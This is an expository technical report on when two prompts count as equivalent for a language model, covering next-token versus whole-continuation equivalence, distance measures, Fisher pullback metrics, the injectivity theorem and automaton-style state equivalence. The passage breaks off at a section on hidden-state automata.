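# When two prompts count as equivalent for a language model over long generations

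## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each small unit of text that could come next. Chat assistants, coding tools and AI agents all run on such models. To answer a prompt, the model produces one unit, then the software appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the model works one step at a time, two prompts can lead to identical probabilities for the next unit and still lead to different answers. So when someone calls two prompts "the same" for a model, they may mean that the prompts agree for one step, for a whole text, or for a long exchange with a user or a tool, which are different conditions.

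### Tokens and the product rule

A language model processes text as tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and special markers, all from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. The prefix is all the text in the model's input at a given moment, whether a person supplied it or the model wrote it. It is usually longer than what the user typed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every user message. The model receives the two as one string. In this report, a prompt is the whole prefix when generation starts.

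For each prefix, the network computes one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the prefix "So long and thanks for". The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

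To get the probability of a longer text, one multiplies. Write y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of a text of length T. Then

p(y₁ … y_T | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_{T−1}).

This is the product rule. In the toy example, the word "the" has probability 0.77 once "all" is added to the prefix, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a complete text includes one more factor, the probability that the model ends the text there by producing a special end-of-text token.

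The rule that a text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities comes from ordinary probability theory, not from an assumption about neural networks. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a distribution over complete strings and gives each prefix the total probability of all the strings that begin with it. A next-token probability is then the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one. When these ratios are multiplied along a text, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the probability of the text. In practice, engineers start from the next-token probabilities instead. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that many language models consist of a network trained on next-token prediction, and the product of the network's outputs defines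 the probability of a text.

The next-token distributions at all prefixes together determine the probability of every text. The distribution at the prompt gives only the first factor in that probability. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) describes this as a tree. The prompt is the root, each token leads down one branch, every branching point has its own next-token distribution, and a complete response is a path from the root to a leaf. An analysis of a single step covers only the root, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tree ten tokens deep has about 10^47 leaves.

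### From probabilities to an actual text

The rule for choosing a token from the distribution is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt always give the same string. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would come up in 44 percent of draws and "that" in 8 percent. According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling tends to produce strange sentences. Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is unlikely, but there are so many of them that the chance of drawing one is significant.

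A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 100, each of the four words has a probability near 0.25.

Changing the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales the results, so two prompts with the same distribution at one temperature also match at every other temperature. Matching greedy outputs are much weaker evidence of equivalence than matching distributions. Two prompts can both produce "all" under greedy decoding even if one gives it a probability of 0.44 and the other 0.95.

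A rollout is a text produced by sampling one token at a time and feeding each token back to the model as input. Teacher forcing instead runs the model on an existing text and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The name comes from training, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each position rather than the ones it would have written. The same calculation works on a trained model, and it gives the probability of a text that the model might never produce on its own.

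Sampling and teacher forcing use the same next-token distributions but visit different prefixes. This matters a great deal in a case Rege constructs, where the model mildly favours the right token along one hidden path through the tree and all tokens are equally likely everywhere else. If there are two tokens and the favoured one has probability 0.6, a rollout follows the path for nineteen steps with probability 0.6^19, or about once in 16,000 attempts. Teacher forcing gets there in one pass, provided the investigator already knows which text to score. So two models, or two prompts, can differ at a prefix that sampling almost never reaches. Conversely, a difference found by teacher forcing may lie at a prefix the model almost never generates.

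### Equivalence relations and two distances

In mathematics, a relation is an equivalence relation if it has three properties. Every object is related to itself. If a is related to b, then b is related to a. If a is related to b and b is related to c, then a is related to c. An equivalence relation sorts objects into groups that don't overlap, called equivalence classes. For example, "has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, and all the people born on 3 May form one of its equivalence classes.

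If a rule gives each object a label, then "has the same label as" is an equivalence relation. For prompts, the label could be the next-token distribution, the distribution over whole answers, or the probability that the answer contains a particular word. Prompts in the same equivalence class are interchangeable with respect to the label, but they may differ in features that the label leaves out.

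A trained model rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different prompts, so we also need to measure how far apart the two distributions are. Two measures are used most often.

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where z runs over all possible outcomes. It equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. With two outcomes it reduces to a subtraction. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten are 0.4 apart.

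The number measures how well the best possible test can tell P from Q after seeing one sample (Tulsiani, 2025, *Information and Coding Theory*). For the coins, the best test is to guess "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. A tester who does this guesses "biased" 90 percent of the time with the biased coin and 50 percent of the time with the fair one, a gap of 0.4. If each coin is equally likely beforehand, the tester is right 70 percent of the time. A sample can also be a whole series of tosses, or a whole text.

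KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the expectation taken under the first distribution:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)].

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero only when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms, the divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads with probability 0.9 is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction it is about 0.37, so the order matters and KL is not strictly a distance. It also has no upper limit. If the second coin always lands heads, the divergence from the fair coin to it is infinite, because a single tail rules that coin out. The divergence from the always-heads coin to the fair one is only log 2, about 0.69, because a fair coin can also produce any run of heads.

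*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) compares two prompts by the KL divergence between the distributions they induce over whole outputs. To estimate it, the paper samples outputs from the original prompt, scores each one by teacher forcing under both prompts, and averages the difference in log-probability. In one example, the open chat model Vicuna-7b was given the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil". GPT-4 saw 100 of the outputs and guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. A garbled string, which an optimisation algorithm found by searching for a close match, had a divergence of 3.7. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because GPT-4's guess doesn't ask for two ways. Still, the closer match by this measure was a string that no human would recognise as a clear request, so how similar two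 prompts look to a person can be a poor guide to how similarly a model will respond to them.

### An example: repeat or toss

Two prompts can give the same token probabilities at each position, considered separately, but different probabilities for whole texts. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, x and y. After prompt A, the model picks x or y with probability 1/2 each and then repeats that token forever. After prompt B, it picks x or y with probability 1/2 each at every step, independently of earlier tokens. Neither text ends, so we compare the first T tokens.

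Both prompts give x and y a probability of 1/2 for the first token, so the next-token distributions are identical. The probabilities also match at a later position, such as the seventh, if we ignore the rest of the text. After A, the seventh token is x exactly when the first token was x, which happens half the time, while after B it is x half the time because of a fresh toss. The same holds at every position, so a chart of token frequencies by position would look the same for both prompts, however many texts went into it.

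The texts themselves are easy to tell apart. With T = 2 there are four of them:

| Text | Probability after A | Probability after B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| xy | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| yx | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| yy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The differences add up to 1, and half of that is a total variation distance of 0.5.

For general T, prompt A puts all its probability on two texts, the constant ones, while B spreads its probability evenly over 2^T texts. The best test is to check whether all the tokens are the same. After A they always are. After B they are with probability 2 × 2^(−T), which is 2^(1−T). The total variation distance is the gap between the two:

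TV = 1 − 2^(1−T).

This is 0 at T = 1, 0.5 at T = 2, and about 0.998 at T = 10, so ten tokens are enough to identify the prompt almost without error.

The KL divergence from A to B is just as short a calculation. Each text that can follow A has probability 1/2 there and 2^(−T) after B, so the log-ratio is always log 2^(T−1), and

KL(A ‖ B) = (T − 1) log 2.

The first token adds nothing and each later token adds log 2, so the divergence grows with the length of the text. The divergence in the other direction is infinite from the second token on, because B can produce xy and A cannot.

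The two prompts differ only in their next-token distributions after the first token. Once x is in the prefix, A gives x a probability of 1 and B still gives it 1/2. The prompts therefore lack continuation equivalence, which requires the same next-token distribution after every shared continuation. Teacher forcing along the text xx reveals the difference at the second position. Greedy decoding might never reveal it, because both prompts produce an unbroken row of x's if the software breaks ties in favour of x.

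### What to compare, how far, and how closely

Anyone who wants to say whether A and B are equivalent has to settle three things, and the same goes for any two prompts.

Whether two prompts count as equivalent depends partly on what is compared. Comparing the tokens at each position separately gives one answer for A and B, and comparing whole texts gives another. Often only some feature of the text matters, such as the final answer or whether a task succeeded. A behaviour map is a rule that reduces a text to such a feature. A and B are equivalent under the map "which letter comes first?" but not under "do both letters occur?"

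The comparison also depends on its horizon, the number of tokens it covers. A and B match as texts at a horizon of one token but not at any longer horizon. Rege uses responses of a fixed length, while Re and colleagues let each text run until the end-of-text token, so the length is random and can differ between prompts.

The last is the tolerance, the largest difference at which two prompts still count as equivalent. With a tolerance of 0.6 in total variation distance, A and B are equivalent over two tokens but not over three, where the distance is 0.75. A tolerance of zero is the natural choice in a proof, but sampling cannot confirm that the difference is exactly zero. Tulsiani shows that it takes at least 3,200 tosses to tell a fair coin from one with a 0.51 chance of heads and be right nine times in ten whichever coin it is. With a tolerance above zero, "close enough" is generally not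 an equivalence relation, so it does not sort prompts into classes. For example, if the tolerance is 0.05, coins with a 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 chance of heads are each close enough to their neighbour, but the outer two are 0.08 apart.

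## Prompts that match on the next token

Two prompts a and b are one-step equivalent if the model gives the same next-token distribution after both. That is, for every token v in the vocabulary,

p(v | a) = p(v | b).

Matching on the next token is an equivalence relation that groups prompts with the same full next-token distribution. It puts A and B from the repeat-or-toss example in the same class.

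One way to look for matches is to pick a next-token distribution and search for a prompt that produces it. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) did this in *Distribution Prompting* with four models, including GPT-2 and Llama3-8B. Their algorithm started from a five-token prompt and swapped tokens one at a time to bring the model's output closer to the target in KL divergence. No prompt can produce some targets, because the network computes its tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers. Targets produced by a language model were easier to match than artificial ones that were equally spread out. This held even after the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens, so the shape of a distribution seems to matter as well as which tokens it favours.

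A search like this finds an approximate match but gives little information about the prompts close to any particular prompt. Researchers use calculus to find which changes to a given prompt preserve its next-token distribution.

### From a change in the prompt to a change in the probabilities

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of d numbers, so a message of n tokens becomes a point x in a space with n × d dimensions. Real messages occupy isolated points in this space, but the rest of the network can process any point, and its output varies smoothly as the point moves. Although swapping one token for another is a jump, this smoothness makes it possible to use calculus. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define distances between prompts. The paper varies only the user's message and holds everything else fixed, including the system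 prompt and the model's weights.

The calculation runs in stages, x → h → ℓ → p. The final hidden state h is the last internal vector the network computes at the last position of the prompt. Multiplying h by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary entry, gives the scores ℓ. Softmax turns these scores into the probabilities p.

Now move x by a small amount δ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the coordinates of x, so to first order the scores change by

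Δ = J δ.

The effect on the probabilities depends on where the scores move. Adding 5 to all of them does nothing, because the softmax divides the common factor out. Raising the score of a token with a probability of one in a billion does almost nothing. To get a single number, take the KL divergence from p to the new distribution p′. Since p′ is proportional to p_v exp(Δ_v), the definition of KL gives

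KL(p ‖ p′) = log Σ p_v exp(Δ_v) − Σ p_v Δ_v.

This is exact if Δ is the actual change in the scores. For small Δ, one can expand the exponential and the logarithm as power series. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ Σ p_v (Δ_v − m)², where m = Σ p_v Δ_v.

So the divergence is about half the variance of the score changes, weighted by the current probabilities. Substituting Δ = Jδ turns the variance into a squared length for δ:

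‖δ‖² = δᵀ Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J δ.

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The whole matrix in brackets is the Fisher information matrix of the distribution. The Jacobian carries it back from the scores to the embeddings, which is why the result is called a pullback metric. This metric measures a change in the prompt by how much it changes the output.

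In the "So long and thanks for" example, the formula is accurate for a small change in score but not for a large one. The word "all" has a probability of 0.44. Raising its score by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.44 × 0.56 × 0.01. The formula predicts a divergence of half the variance, or 0.00123, and the exact value is 0.00124. If the score rises by 5, the formula gives 3.08, but the exact value is 1.99.

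### Directions that change nothing at first

Some directions have length zero under this metric, and together they form its kernel. To first order, a small step in one of these directions changes all the scores equally or not at all. In the two models that Cavanagh and colleagues studied, h has as many entries as the embedding of a single token. A nine-token message to the smaller Qwen3 chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 coordinates, but changing them can move h in at most 1,024 independent directions. The kernel therefore has at least 8,192 dimensions.

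Even outside the kernel, most directions may matter very little. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same metric for changes made inside the network instead of to the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that mattered ranged from 2 to 17 percent of the layer's width across layers. In the early and middle layers of two eight-billion-parameter models, an approximate calculation gave less than 0.2 percent, or about eight of 4,096 directions.

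However, the kernel is defined at a single point, and a direction in the kernel at one point may not be in it at another. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a prompt has two coordinates, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by x₁² + x₂². At (1, 0) the gap is 1, which gives the first token a probability of 0.73. A tiny change in x₂ has no first-order effect there, so that direction is in the kernel. But moving in that direction to (1, 1) raises the gap to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The points with the same distribution as (1, 0) form a circle, so a path that preserves the distribution has to keep changing direction.

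Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, had already built an algorithm that makes these turns. It repeatedly computes the pullback metric, picks a random direction of length zero and takes a short step. A companion algorithm deliberately leaves the equivalence class by following directions of non-zero length. The researchers measured changes in the output by Euclidean distance. For a vector of probabilities, this gives the same kernel as the Fisher version, since both lengths are zero exactly when no probability changes.

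Their equivalence classes are narrower than those of one-step equivalence. One-step equivalence requires only that two points produce the same distribution, but two points in the same class here must also be connected by a curve along which the distribution never changes.

The tests used classifiers and fill-in-the-blank models, not text generators. In one test, the researchers ran each algorithm for 1,000 steps on eight hate-speech sentences, using a BERT model that others had trained to detect hate speech. They then decoded the resulting points into words and classified the new sentences. Some changed class even with the algorithm designed to stay within the original class, though that class kept a higher probability than it did with the companion algorithm. Some changes are expected because a walk through embedding space usually ends at a point that matches no real token, and decoding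 it into words moves it to a different point. This is a general difficulty with the method, since an equivalence class can be a large, smooth surface in embedding space and contain only one prompt that anyone could type.

### One-token edits to bank messages

Cavanagh and colleagues asked whether the metric can predict the effect of real edits. They wrote messages like those customers send to a bank's chatbot, picked 200, and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token with one of its near neighbours in embedding space. Including the originals, there were 10,200 prompts per model. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small, an older model with no training as an assistant.

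Within each family of 51 prompts, the researchers compared every pair. They measured the true difference by the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over both directions. They then checked how well various distances between the prompts put the pairs in the right order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over the 200 families:

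| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher length, metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher length, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length, integrated along the straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Euclidean distance poorly predicts how much a single-token swap changes the output, because all the swaps are about the same size in embedding space while their effects vary widely. The Fisher metric at one prompt does better but is still quite inaccurate, because even a one-token edit is too large for a first-order approximation. Halfway between two prompts, the Fisher length of the same step is typically about 1.6 times its value at the ends on Qwen3 and about four times on GPT-2. Adding up the lengths along the path accounts for this change.

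The high correlations support the theory, but the path distance doesn't save testers any computation. It requires six evaluations of the model's derivatives, including one at the edited prompt, whereas running the edited prompt once gives the exact answer. Testers could save computation if the metric at the original message ranked untested edits well. On this task, the metric's correlation was 0.35 on GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen3, the newer model, it was 0.22 compared with 0.21, so the metric added almost nothing.

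The most disruptive edits were to function words such as pronouns and prepositions. In one example, Qwen3 had a system prompt instructing it to respond in the customer's language. It answered the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" in English, with an apology and a request for details. Replacing "you" with "Vous" produced a reply entirely in French, the largest effect of the message's 50 edits, while changing "shut" to "shuts" had almost no effect. The path distance ranked the "Vous" edit second out of 50, and Euclidean distance ranked it 32nd.

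In this case the first token was a good guide to the rest of the reply, but the study doesn't establish how often that is true. Cavanagh and colleagues write that their correlations are for the first token of the reply and have yet to be tested on later ones. Comparing first tokens may mostly measure how a reply opens, so replies that begin with "Sure" and "Certainly" could count as very different even if they are identical from the second word on.

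### Why the next token leaves the future open

The opposite and more serious error is to treat two prompts as equivalent because they agree on the first token, when they may disagree later. The architecture of language models makes this kind of disagreement easy. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, point out that the next-token prediction depends only on the final state at the last position. The rest of the prompt affects that prediction only through this one vector, but the prediction after that draws on much more than this vector.

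Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that use attention. At each position in the text, a layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. This is how information moves between positions. When a new token is added, attention at its position can use the keys and values from every position in the prompt, at every layer.

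Those keys and values don't change as the text grows, because a token can only affect its own position and later ones. The software therefore usually stores them in a key-value cache. The final hidden state h comes from the top layer and isn't cached. It is used only to compute the probabilities for one token. Two prompts could have the same h but different caches, in which case the next position would attend to different keys and values.

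Suppose one prompt is "The code is 7294. Write OK, then write the code", and a second is identical except that the code is 7295. A capable model will put nearly all its probability on "OK" after both, so they almost match on the next token. But their caches differ from the code onwards. Once "OK" is in the text, attention can retrieve the code from the cache, and the two outputs diverge. Comparing the prompts at the last position can't distinguish a fact that never affects the output from one that affects it only later.

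### Exact matches and the injectivity theorem

In trained transformers, different prompts hardly ever match exactly on the next token. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that distinct prompts almost surely have distinct final states at the last position, so the map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective.

The theorem applies to transformers that predict each token from the preceding ones, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It has three further assumptions:

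- The network's components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. The activation functions in all 18 model families that the researchers surveyed meet this condition.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The steps can use the whole dataset or small batches. Developers often train large models with adaptive methods such as Adam, which this statement does not cover.

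"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random choice of initial weights.

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass on that token's embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to the first position where they differ and copy the information there. So the weights that make these two prompts collide have measure zero, and random initial weights avoid them with probability 1. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to the maximum length, so the same is true for all pairs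 at once. A gradient-descent step can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't create collisions.

Two distinct states give the same next-token distribution if multiplying their difference by the unembedding matrix W gives a vector whose entries are all equal. W typically has far more rows than columns (151,936 and 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B). Matrices of that shape for which such a pair of states exists also form a set of measure zero, so the same kind of argument excludes them.

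You can build an exception by hand by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing. Rounding also creates exceptions, because the theorem is about real numbers and computers store only so many digits. If each of the 1,024 entries of h takes up 16 bits, h has at most 2^16384 possible values, or about 10^4932. There are about 10^5180 strings of 1,000 tokens, so some must share a final state, and therefore a next-token distribution. Nearly all of these strings would be gibberish, though, and the counting argument doesn't show how to find a colliding pair.

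Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions and found none. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and public code and, in each of several models, compared the final states of all pairs, about 5 billion. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were mostly near-duplicates that differed by a few line breaks at the end. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

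They then built prompts that should lead to the same next token. Some asked for the same translation or sum but put different separators, such as an arrow or a colon, between question and answer. Others began with one of 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next token was "dog". In three models, different prompts still produced clearly distinct last-token states. In the "dog" test on Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the final layer was 6.2, compared with a collision threshold of one millionth.

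These prompts share a predicted token, which is a weaker condition than sharing a distribution. The distances are also Euclidean distances between states, which can mislead because, as the Fisher metric shows, two states can be far apart and still give almost the same probabilities. For example, if "dog" has a probability of 0.999, raising its score by one unit changes the distribution by a KL divergence of less than 0.0005. So the experiments support the claim that exact matches are absent in practice, but they don't show that the next-token distributions differ noticeably.

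If we ignore rounding, the theorem implies that each exact class of one-step equivalence nearly always contains a single prompt. An exact match would then guarantee the same future only because the two prompts are identical. Any useful comparison of different prompts has to allow some tolerance, and a near match on the next token doesn't guarantee the same future. After "jumps over the lazy", a model may be almost certain of "dog" whatever passage came before, but that passage is still in the cache and can affect everything that follows.

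## Prompts that match on every continuation

To rule out later differences of this kind, we have to compare two prompts over longer continuations. Two prompts u and v are k-step equivalent if the model gives every string w of up to k tokens the same probability after both:

p(w | u) = p(w | v).

One-step equivalence is the case k = 1. Continuation equivalence requires the next-token distributions to match after every shared continuation, however long:

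p(t | uw) = p(t | vw) for every token t and every string w,

where uw is the prompt u followed by the string w. The end-of-text token counts as a token, so continuation-equivalent prompts also give the same distribution of answer lengths.

By the product rule, the probability of a k-token string is the product of its next-token probabilities. If two prompts have the same next-token distribution after every continuation of fewer than k tokens, they give every k-token string the same probability. Conversely, p(t | uw) = p(wt | u) / p(w | u), so matching string probabilities give matching next-token distributions. Two prompts are therefore continuation equivalent exactly when they are k-step equivalent for every k. The ratio is defined only when p(w | u) is above zero. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but some examples below give certain tokens zero probability. In those examples,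 only continuations that can occur count.

Raising k only adds conditions for equivalence, so two prompts that differ at one k also differ at every larger k. Classes can therefore split as k grows but never merge. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes this as a sequence of finer and finer partitions. The coarsest groups histories by the distribution of the next symbol, and each later partition takes one more future symbol into account. Continuation equivalence is the limit of this sequence. In the repeat-or-toss example, A and B share a class at k = 1 and separate at k = 2.

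### Adding the same token to both prompts

Continuation equivalent prompts stay equivalent when the same token is appended to both. This matters because a language model generates text by appending tokens. To prove it, suppose u and v are continuation equivalent, and append a token t to both. For any string w, tw is a continuation of both u and v, so the next-token distributions after utw and vtw match. Since this holds for every w, ut and vt are continuation equivalent. Repeating the argument for each token shows that the prompts also stay equivalent when the same message is appended to both.

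Two one-step equivalent prompts may no longer be one-step equivalent after the same token is appended to both. A and B match on the first token, but they no longer match after x is appended to each. In general, if u and v are k-step equivalent, then for any token t, ut and vt are guaranteed only to be (k−1)-step equivalent.

Suppose a relation between prompts guarantees that related prompts have the same next-token distribution and stay related when the same token is appended to both. Related prompts are then continuation equivalent, because they stay related after any string w is appended, so their next-token distributions still match. We can therefore prove that two prompts are continuation equivalent without checking every continuation. It is enough to find a feature that has the same value for both prompts, determines the next-token distribution, and changes with each added token in a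 way that depends only on its current value and that token.

### The Myhill–Nerode relation

The same idea has long been used in formal language theory, where a language is a set of strings. The Myhill–Nerode relation treats two strings u and v as equivalent if, for every string w, uw and vw are either both in the set or both outside it. For example, if the set contains all strings with an even number of a's, two strings are equivalent exactly when their counts of a's are both even or both odd, so there are two classes.

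A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It reads a string one token at a time, updating its state after each token, and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem says that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the relation has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives a standard example of a language that no finite automaton can recognise: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The strings a, aa, aaa and so on all belong to different classes because each needs a different number of b's to complete it, so a machine would need a separate state for every count of a's.

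In the same language, putting text in front of two equivalent strings can break the equivalence. No ending can turn b or ba into a member of the language, so b and ba are equivalent. With an a in front, b becomes ab, which is a member, and ba becomes aba, which no ending can turn into one. In a chat model, the text in front of a user's message includes the system prompt, so two messages could be equivalent under one system prompt and not under another.

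*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) adapts the relation to language models by replacing set membership with the next-token distribution. Requiring these distributions to be equal gives continuation equivalence. A model with finitely many classes behaves like a finite automaton in which each state has its own next-token distribution, and the smallest such automaton again has one state per class.

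Carrasco and colleagues' framework also allows looser comparisons that still sort prompts into classes. One requires only that the most probable next token be the same after every continuation, which guarantees that greedy decoding gives both prompts the same output. They also prove that testing a limited set of continuations never separates prompts that are equivalent under the full relation. So a test can show that two prompts differ, but passing it usually doesn't prove that they are equivalent. The exception is when the model's number of classes is known and the tests have already separated that many, because no further test can then split them.

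### Causal states

Physicists who study time series use the same relation. In computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, a causal state is the set of all histories that share the same distribution over futures. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does.

A summary of a prompt is lossless if it contains enough information to compute the probability of every continuation. If such a summary gives two prompts the same label, every continuation has the same probability after both, so they are continuation equivalent. Prompts from different classes must therefore get different labels, and a lossless summary needs at least one label per class. The class itself is a lossless summary. Appending the same token to equivalent prompts leaves them equivalent, so the current class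 and the next token determine the next class, and a machine could keep generating from the class alone after discarding the prompt.

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a summary as the average uncertainty, in bits, about which label will come up. They show that any summary that predicts as well as the causal states needs at least as many bits. A summary that needs exactly as many is the same as the causal states except on histories of probability zero. These theorems assume an infinitely long past and a stationary process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time. Prompts are finite, however, and the size in bits depends on how often each prompt occurs. The argument about labels requires none of these assumptions.

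Merging two classes makes predictions worse, though possibly not at first. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model receives prompt A or prompt B. Someone who knows which prompt it was faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the first two tokens after A and 2 bits after B, or 1.5 bits on average. Someone who gives both prompts the same label has to use the average of the two distributions, which gives xx and yy a probability of 3/8 each and xy and yx a probability of 1/8 each. Merging the labels therefore increases the uncertainty by 0.31 bits, to 1.81. For the first token alone, merging adds no uncertainty and saves one bit of memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that, for any L, histories that match for L symbols and differ later can share a label if the aim is to predict only L symbols. A summary built to predict the next token can therefore omit information that later tokens depend on.

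Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in a trained transformer, each class of exactly equivalent prompts nearly always contains a single prompt, so the smallest lossless summary of a prompt is the prompt itself. Causal states are more informative about tasks. A game or puzzle may have few states that matter, and researchers can test whether a model treats different histories the same way when they lead to the same state.

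### Two models or two prompts

If two models have the same next-token distribution at every prefix, the product rule implies that they give every text the same probability. Training on next-token prediction can therefore, in principle, teach a model the whole distribution over texts. This result compares two models, and it is easy to confuse with a statement about two prompts.

Two prompts to one model can match on the next token without matching on longer continuations. Two models are guaranteed to match on every continuation if they agree on the next token after every prefix, but these prompts agree only on the first token and may differ on every token after it.

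Fixing the prompt u in front of a model gives a new model whose prefixes are the strings that follow u, and fixing v gives another. Continuation equivalence means that these two models agree at every prefix. One-step equivalence requires agreement only at the empty prefix, before either model has generated any text.

### A chain that delays the difference

Two prompts that match for many tokens may still differ later. For example, a machine might have a chain of n states, numbered from 1 to n. In each state except the last, it writes "a" and moves to the next state. In state n, it stays there and writes "b" forever.

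The machine writes n−1 a's before the first b when it starts in state 1, and n−2 when it starts in state 2. The two outputs agree for n−2 tokens and differ at token n−1, where the first has "a" and the second has "b". For any horizon k, a chain with k+2 states therefore contains two states that are k-step equivalent but not (k+1)-step equivalent.

Two prompts in plain English can produce nearly identical outputs for many tokens before the outputs differ. Suppose both prompts ask the model to count from 1 to 50 and then give a code, which is 7294 in one prompt and 7295 in the other. A capable model's outputs will match almost exactly for all 50 numbers. Testers who compared only the first 30 tokens would find no sign of the difference.

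For a machine with known states, there is a systematic way to find the classes, called partition refinement. It starts by grouping states with the same next-token distribution. In each later round, two states stay together only if they were together before and, for every token they can write, their next states were also together before. After round k, the groups are the classes of k-step equivalence. For the chain with n = 5:

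| Round k | Groups of states | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} | State 5 writes "b" |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} | State 4 leads to state 5 |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | State 3 leads to state 4 |
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | State 2 leads to state 3 |

A fifth round makes no splits. Once a round makes no splits, no later round can, because it would apply the same rule to the same groups. Every round before the first one without a split adds at least one group. A machine with n states can have at most n groups, and if it has more than one class, the first round produces at least two. The process therefore reaches its final groups by round n−1, and the chain takes all n−1 rounds.

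Refinement is much faster than comparing states string by string. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) starts with a simple argument for automata that accept or reject strings. As two copies of the machine read the same string from different states, they pass through pairs of states, and there are only n² pairs. If a pair comes up twice, the part of the string in between can be removed. So if any string distinguishes the two states, some string of at most n² tokens does. With five states and a vocabulary of two tokens, there are still about 34 million strings of 25 tokens to check, whereas refinement takes four short rounds.

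### When the states are hidden

In the chain, the starting state and the tokens so far determine the machine's current state. In a more general probabilistic automaton, the same token can lead to several states, so the tokens determine only the probabilities of the possible current states. Hidden Markov models, which statisticians use for speech and DNA sequences, are of this kind.

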